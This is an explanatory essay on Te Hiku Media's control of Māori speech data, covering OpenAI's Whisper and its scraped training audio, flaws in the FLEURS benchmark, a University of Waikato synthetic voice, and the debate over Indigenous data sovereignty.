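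Refusal could also expose learners to worse pronunciation, because a company that cannot get good recordings may build a Māori voice from poor ones. Te Hiku can prevent this only if the company wants its data enough to accept conditions. Some companies can proceed without asking, as OpenAI did when it trained Whisper on Māori audio from the web.

### Traditional knowledge in the archive

Te Hiku's interviews with elders also contain knowledge about medicines, food plants, rivers and the sea. At Davos, Jones said that traditional knowledge about the climate and environment has commercial value and asked why international corporations should be allowed to mine it. One possible use he mentioned was finding new medicines in forests, insects and the sea floor.

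Speech recognition makes this concern more pressing. While the interviews exist only as audio, a company looking for medicinal plants would need a fluent speaker to listen to thousands of hours. Once software has transcribed them, the company could search the text in seconds. Jones looked forward to this kind of search in 2019, when he spoke of Māori using language tools to "mine our own data".

The argument supports withholding the archive, but it hardly applies to the sentences that volunteers read aloud in 2018, because Te Hiku chose them for their sounds and they are unlikely to reveal anything about medicine. Jones and Mahelona therefore need their other claims to justify keeping those recordings from Common Voice. Jones also gave no example of a company profiting from knowledge in Te Hiku's archive, so the argument is a warning about what could happen.

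### Getting te reo onto phones

Even an excellent Māori speech model is of limited use if people have to visit a special website for it. Kevin Scannell, a computer scientist who works on Irish, told the Pulitzer Center that a text-reading website is "not the same as making it available in everybody's hand on their phone". Taiuru said in 2025 that young people barely used te reo on social media when the platforms did not support it.

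Te Hiku can reach phone users through its own apps, such as Rongo, which takes about 40 milliseconds to process each second of speech. But Apple and Google control the assistants built into most phones, and an app cannot make Siri answer in te reo. Mahelona complains in his slides that Apple uses "privacy" to maintain its walled garden.

Jones accepts that Te Hiku will eventually need such partners, and he told TRENDS that it develops data licences with companies that want to work with it. In a negotiation, Apple could offer access to millions of phones, but it might be able to replace some of Te Hiku's data with data from the web. Te Hiku's recordings may be worth less to a partner the longer it waits, but if it agreed too early, it could give up the control it has spent years defending.

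### A Māori voice from under eight hours of speech

A University of Waikato project suggests that other Māori developers can build synthetic voices, at least, without a huge open dataset. Te Taka Keegan, a computer scientist, and his student Kingsley Eng built a voice in the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect from recordings of one consenting speaker, Ngaringi Katipa, according to a May 2026 IEEE Spectrum article reposted by Telkom University. Te Hiku's refusal would greatly hinder these developers if good tools required such datasets.

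Katipa first recorded 4.5 hours of speech by reading aloud from books. The team then recorded her reading a list of sentences and words, some very rare, that came from Keegan's brother Peter, a Māori linguist. After cleaning the recordings, they had 7 hours and 45 minutes of speech, whereas developers usually recommend hundreds of hours. Eng found that the model learned much better when he first converted the text into phonemes, the units of sound in a language, because it no longer had to learn the pronunciation rules. He tried three open-source systems and chose Piper, which can run offline.

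The voice had a word error rate of 6.78%, or about one word in fifteen. For a synthetic voice, this rate normally comes from transcribing its speech and comparing the transcript with the original text, so it measures how intelligible the voice is and cannot be compared with Te Hiku's figures for transcription. Keegan and Eng also asked 68 fluent speakers, some of them Katipa's relatives, to tell the synthetic voice from the human one. They were right 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

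Google gave money without asking for ownership or setting conditions, and Catalyst IT, a Wellington company, donated a year of hosting and computing. The team could therefore accept corporate help without handing over Katipa's voice, which Keegan wants her tribes to look after. Te Hiku's refusal to publish its recordings does not seem to have been an obstacle and may even have helped, since the University of Waikato's *A new reo Māori AI Voice*, which describes a student project under Keegan, lists Te Hiku as an external partner.

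The Māori-owned project depended on open technology, including some made specifically for te reo and published for anyone to use. The team adapted Eng's phoneme rules from a trial set of Māori pronunciation rules in eSpeak NG, a free speech program.

Speech recognition is also a harder test of the drawbacks of refusal. A recogniser has to cope with many speakers, dialects and noisy rooms, so it needs far more varied recordings than a synthetic voice, which imitates one person speaking clearly. Keegan's longer-term plan is for each tribe to own a large language model in its own dialect, which typically needs far more data than a synthetic voice. In Te Ao Māori News' *University of Waikato AI voice project backs Māori-led sovereign AI* (2026), he pointed out that the big companies have billions of dollars and hundreds, maybe thousands, of engineers.

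## OpenAI's Whisper and Te Hiku's criticism of it

OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, released Whisper on 21 September 2022. Whisper turns speech into text in dozens of languages, including te reo Māori, and anyone can download it for free. Lionbridge had offered to pay for Māori speech, and Mozilla had asked Te Hiku to donate it. OpenAI instead collected its audio from the web without asking Te Hiku, which could object only afterwards.

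### How OpenAI assembled the training data

*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2022) describes a training set of 680,000 hours of audio that OpenAI found on the web together with transcripts. Academic researchers typically used about 1,000 hours of carefully transcribed speech. OpenAI accepted rougher transcripts to get far more audio. The paper does not list the websites, so Māori broadcasters cannot tell from it whether their programmes are in the set.

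OpenAI sorted the data mostly with software, which discarded transcripts that looked machine-made, such as those all in capitals. A detector then predicted the spoken language of each recording, and another program identified the language of its transcript. If the languages matched, OpenAI used the pair to train Whisper to transcribe. If they differed and the transcript was in English, it used the pair to train Whisper to translate into English. It dropped all other pairs. An interview in te reo with te reo captions would therefore count as transcription data, and the same interview with English subtitles as translation data.

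### What the 1,381 hours contain

Te Hiku and several news reports have said that Whisper was trained on 1,381 hours of te reo, and Te Hiku also cites 338 hours of Hawaiian. Both numbers come from a chart in the appendix to *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, which lists them only under translation. The chart gives hours of transcription data for 74 languages besides English, and Māori is not one of them. The 1,381 hours are therefore recordings that OpenAI's software classified as Māori and that came with English text.

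That classification may often be wrong. The chart lists 8,263 hours of Welsh translation data, more than for French or Spanish. Radford and colleagues at OpenAI found that most of it was English speech with English captions, which the detector had mistaken for Welsh. English recordings mistaken for Māori would have entered the Māori total in the same way, and the researchers do not report checking for them. The chart also lists 1,614 hours of Latin, more than for Māori. The web is unlikely to have held that much spoken Latin with English captions, so Welsh was probably not the only language affected.

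Whisper's test scores give some indirect evidence. OpenAI tested Whisper on FLEURS, a public set of sentences read aloud in about a hundred languages. The table shows results for large-v2, the most accurate version in the paper. BLEU rates a translation from 0 to 100 by how closely its wording matches a human translation.

| Language | Hours of transcription data | Hours of translation data | Word error rate | BLEU, into English |
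|---|---|---|---|---|
| Māori | none listed | 1,381 | 38.5% | 10.2 |
| Yoruba | none listed | 432 | 94.8% | 1.4 |
| Icelandic | 16 | 84 | 38.2% | 9.1 |
| Welsh | 73 | 8,263 | 33.0% | 13.0 |
| Swedish | 2,119 | 1,055 | 8.5% | 35.3 |

Whisper translates te reo poorly for a language with so many listed hours, but this is weak evidence that many of those hours were English mislabelled as te reo. Tamil, with 1,484 hours, scored only 9.2, and across all languages the amount of translation data explains only about a quarter of the variation in scores.

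The transcription score suggests that at least some of the audio was genuine te reo. FLEURS includes 13 other languages for which OpenAI listed translation data but no transcription data, and large-v2 had a WER above 75% in every one for which the paper gives a score. Its WER for Māori was about half that. English captions on New Zealand programmes often leave Māori words untranslated, so Whisper could have learned some spellings from them, and the regular spelling of te reo would also have helped. But Whisper did about as well in Icelandic with only 16 hours of transcribed speech, so it could have reached its Māori score with far less than 1,381 hours of genuine te reo.

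The chart shows how many hours the software labelled as Māori, but not how many of them contained te reo, who was speaking or whether any of the audio came from Te Hiku. The figure of 1,381 hours is therefore not a reliable measure of how much Māori speech OpenAI took. The objection about consent does not depend on the total, since OpenAI would have needed the same permission for a hundred hours.

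### The essay and the fine-tuning experiment

Te Hiku published its criticism on the blog of Papa Reo, its language technology project. *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023) contrasted the news coverage of image generators, which artists were accusing of copyright infringement, with the near silence about Whisper. The essay was online by 8 February, when the software developer Willison (2023) quoted its main questions on his blog, in *8th February 2023*. These were where the developers of Whisper and FLEURS got their Indigenous data, who gave them access to it, and who gave them the right to make a derived work from it and release that work openly.

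The question about derived works concerns the model as well as the recordings. OpenAI published the model but did not release the recordings, so a company can build a Māori product on Whisper while Māori cannot check whose speech was used to train it. Whether the law treats a trained model as a derived work is a separate question. In April 2023, Context called rights over scraped training data "a legal grey area". Some of the audio may belong to broadcasters, who might have agreed to its use if OpenAI had asked. Until the sources of the audio are known, nobody can determine who should have given permission.

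The essay also warns that authoritarian governments could adapt Whisper to monitor Indigenous groups, according to extracts in the Open University's *Cultural Case Study*. Any good speech recogniser carries this risk, but Te Hiku bans surveillance in the terms of its online service and can cut off a user who breaks them. OpenAI cannot recall copies of Whisper that people have already downloaded.

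Te Hiku had also been excited by Whisper, because it saw a chance to make a bilingual model for Māori and English. It fine-tuned Whisper by continuing the model's training on a smaller, more specialised collection of recordings that Te Hiku looks after under its Kaitiakitanga License. Best of AI's summary of the essay, *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in colonisation*, describes a significant fall in word error rate, along with punctuation and more faithful word-for-word transcripts. Te Hiku nevertheless ruled out using such a model in production, citing the ethics of how OpenAI obtained its data and the potential harm to Indigenous languages.

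Te Hiku gave up a quick route to a better bilingual tool when it chose not to build on Whisper. Such a tool would have depended on recordings whose speakers Te Hiku could not identify or ask for permission, which is what it criticises OpenAI for. Duncan and colleagues later explained that data sovereignty obliges them to use data "collected with proper permissions", and Te Hiku trained a bilingual model from scratch. That model has 120 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), compared with 1,550 million in Whisper's large versions and 1,000 million in MMS, a multilingual speech model from Meta.

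Te Hiku's recordings greatly improved Whisper in the experiment. This also suggests that OpenAI had not obtained an equivalent collection from the web, and that the recordings were still valuable to anyone who already had the model.

OpenAI did not respond when the news site Context asked for comment. Context quoted a general statement from OpenAI's website about working "with industry leaders and policymakers" to make AI trustworthy, which answers none of the essay's questions. Jones told Context that developers were scraping data with little regard for bias or intellectual property rights. He did not object to the technology itself, and said generative AI could "absolutely assist" in reviving Indigenous languages.

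### A request to retrain Whisper without Māori

The essay led to a public discussion on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at the company, opened the discussion, titled *Māori language governance & removal*. She proposed that the people responsible for Whisper work with Māori on how their data could be used, then retrain and re-release the model without te reo.

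Sanchit Gandhi, who worked on speech models at Hugging Face, pointed out that Mitchell had posted on the page of an English-only version. Mitchell replied that she had chosen it because it was the most downloaded. Gandhi confirmed that the multilingual versions had used about 1,400 hours of Māori data from the web, but said that Hugging Face could not retrain them. OpenAI had released 11 models but not the dataset, so only OpenAI could retrain them.

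Gandhi suggested a way to stop Whisper from producing Māori transcripts. Whisper writes its output one token at a time, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a special marker. Near the start it chooses a marker for the language it has detected, and it then writes the text in that language. To make the choice, it gives each possible token *i* a score *z*, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

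p(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Gandhi's method sets the score of the Māori marker to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero, so Whisper never chooses it. Whisper picks the next most likely language instead and transcribes the speech as if it were, for example, Indonesian.

The method changes how someone runs the model but not its parameters, so whatever Whisper learned from Māori speech remains, and anyone else who downloads it can leave the block off. Whisper might also still transcribe some Māori words under another language's marker, because it uses the same set of tokens for all its languages.

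Retraining would remove the influence of any recordings that OpenAI left out, but OpenAI would first have to find them. If it deleted everything labelled Māori, it might throw away a good deal of English and still miss te reo spoken in programmes that the detector had classified as English.

Mahelona then joined the discussion and asked how the makers of FLEURS had obtained their data. He said Te Hiku wanted to know what the data was, where it came from and how OpenAI had obtained it, and added, "It's not that we want access to the data used". Gandhi directed him to the published description of FLEURS and said that OpenAI had used it to test Whisper, not to train it. This answered the question about FLEURS, but Gandhi knew no more about the web audio than OpenAI had published.

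Mahelona was asking for much less than Mitchell, and his request has a basis in Māori data sovereignty principles from 2018, which the Open University reproduces. Under these principles, all data has a whakapapa, or genealogy, and its records should show where it came from, why it was collected and which parties were involved. OpenAI could have met much of this standard by listing the websites it used and the hours of audio it took from each, without releasing the audio itself.

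### Faults in the public test

FLEURS had a documented origin, but its Māori was poor. Duncan and colleagues assessed it as they would a student's work. Its makers took English sentences from Wikipedia, had professionals translate them into Māori, and recorded people reading the translations. The Māori part has 1,211 recordings of only 421 different sentences. There appear to be only four readers, two of them with poor pronunciation. The translator described heavy traffic as *taumaha*, which refers to physical or emotional weight, and misplaced many macrons, the marks that show long vowels.

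Some readers also misread the text. Duncan and colleagues quote a 15-word fragment in which the reader changed five words, including *hiahia* ("want"), which became *haehae* ("slash"). A program that wrote down exactly what the reader said would get a WER of 5/15, or 33%, on this fragment, because FLEURS compares its output with the written sentence. Whisper's 38.5% therefore includes some errors by the readers. A model could also improve its score by guessing what the reader should have said.

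The problem also affects languages other than te reo. *Data Quality Issues in Multilingual Speech Datasets* (Lau, Chen and colleagues at Google, 2025) audited the public speech datasets FLEURS, Common Voice and VoxPopuli and found significant quality problems in some of the languages.

### Te Hiku's own test

Te Hiku's alternative is Te Taumata, the private benchmark on which its WER fell from 27% to 10%. It has 4,835 sentences from 37 speakers, and its vocabulary is about three times as large as that of the Māori part of FLEURS. It contains roughly ten and a half hours of natural speech, in which people talk over each other and give one-word answers. Separate parts cover elders, younger first-language speakers, people who learned te reo later, speakers who switch between Māori and English, and New Zealand English. The part that matters most to Te Hiku is Native Sound, which covers four elders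 born before 1930.

The fall in WER that Te Hiku reported in 2024 shows that the model became much better at the speech Te Hiku most wants to transcribe. It is weaker evidence of how well the model transcribes te reo from elsewhere, because Te Hiku drew the test from its own archive, which leans towards the speech of the Far North. A model trained on other recordings from that archive has an advantage over Whisper on this test in accent, subject matter and place names.

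As the model improved on the elders' speech, it got worse on FLEURS and slightly worse on younger first-language speakers and bilingual speech. Duncan and colleagues suggest that it did worse on FLEURS because that dataset lacks native-speaker sound, and they accept the other losses because the community prioritises the elders. The faults in FLEURS make this explanation plausible, but the model may also have become more specialised in northern elders at the expense of other speakers, as the slight losses on Te Hiku's own test suggest. Recordings of natural speech from several other tribes would help to distinguish between the two explanations, and Te Hiku plans to add more dialects.

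Keeping Te Taumata private also protects its value as a test. If the recordings and transcripts were on the web, companies could scrape them for training data, and a high score might only show that a model had been trained on the answers.

### How newer models compare

NVIDIA, whose toolkit Te Hiku used, reports that Te Hiku's later models transcribe te reo with 92% accuracy and bilingual speech with 82%. If accuracy here means one minus the word error rate, the models get about one Māori word in twelve wrong, and more than twice as many in bilingual speech. The NZ Herald described the 92% rate as the best in the world. In RNZ's *Why Google Maps can't pronounce Māori place names* (2024), Jones complained that global technology companies still lagged in te reo, and he told the Herald that they built their tools without proficient speakers.

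Te Hiku's model was probably more accurate than Whisper, but it is unclear by how much. Te Hiku's error rate was 8% and Whisper's was 38.5%, but Whisper's figure comes from FLEURS, on which Te Hiku's own model was getting worse. The comparison is also old, since companies have released several generations of models after Whisper, though the article that Telkom University reposted in May 2026 still repeats the 92% and 82% figures.

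*Free Maori Speech to Text Transcription*, from the American voice technology company ElevenLabs, now advertises a WER of 3.1% on FLEURS and 5.5% on Common Voice for the company's Scribe model. It does not make clear whether these figures are for te reo, another language or a group of languages. If they are for te reo, Scribe makes about a twelfth as many errors on FLEURS as Whisper did in 2022. That would be great progress on read sentences, but the score would be less useful to Te Hiku for judging how well Scribe transcribes an interview with an elder. If misreadings like the one above are common, the score would also suggest that Scribe had learned to predict the written text.

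Researchers are still testing models on very small samples of natural Māori speech. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Multilingual Oral History Research* (2026) uses a single recording of nine and a half minutes, whose speakers switch between English, te reo and Chinese languages. An overall score on the recording's 1,198 words would reflect how well a model handles switches between languages, but it could not show whether the model had become better than Te Hiku's at transcribing te reo.

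Companies have made progress with the language in chatbots. Glasswings' *Māori Text-to-Speech Model Spurns Big Tech's Values* (2026), which quotes the same IEEE Spectrum article that Telkom University reposted, says AI assistants including Claude and Perplexity perform impressively in te reo. It attributes this to text and audio produced by Māori communities and academics, which companies scraped without permission. Keegan, who built the synthetic voice at Waikato, complained that the companies had done so "with no input from us, and we don't own the output". Improvements in the models weaken Jones's complaint about quality but not Keegan's.

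### What refusal can still protect

Unlike Lionbridge and Mozilla, a company that scrapes the web can collect speech from any page it can reach without Te Hiku's cooperation. Te Hiku can still withhold the sentences that volunteers read in 2018, the tapes it has never put online and its private test. But it cannot withhold the te reo that broadcasters, schools and ordinary speakers have posted publicly, or copies of its own programmes on other people's websites.

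Te Hiku's own platform lets it set the terms of use and keep recordings behind a login. But software can usually copy recordings that anyone can play without logging in, whatever the terms are.

Under Jones's plan, learners would see a transcript beside each elder's interview. If Te Hiku published those pages openly, each would pair a recording with its transcript, the kind of data OpenAI collected. Te Hiku would have to choose between making the interviews easy for learners to find and making them hard for companies to take.

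Sharing audio without transcripts would offer less protection than it once did. Mahelona had warned earlier that methods needing little labelled audio could let companies bypass communities altogether. Radford and colleagues explain that some models first learn the patterns of speech from raw audio, and developers then fine-tune them on a much smaller transcribed set. By 2021, researchers had used up to a million hours of unlabelled audio this way. Whisper itself needed transcripts, but years of untranscribed Māori radio would be useful to a company using the other method.

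Scraping the web is least likely to supply the speech of elders like those in Native Sound. Few people born before 1930 recorded themselves for the web, and much of their surviving speech is on tapes in collections like Te Hiku's. A company that wants its software to understand or imitate those speakers still has a reason to negotiate with Te Hiku. If it only wants a Māori transcription service good enough to sell, it may be able to build one from public audio.
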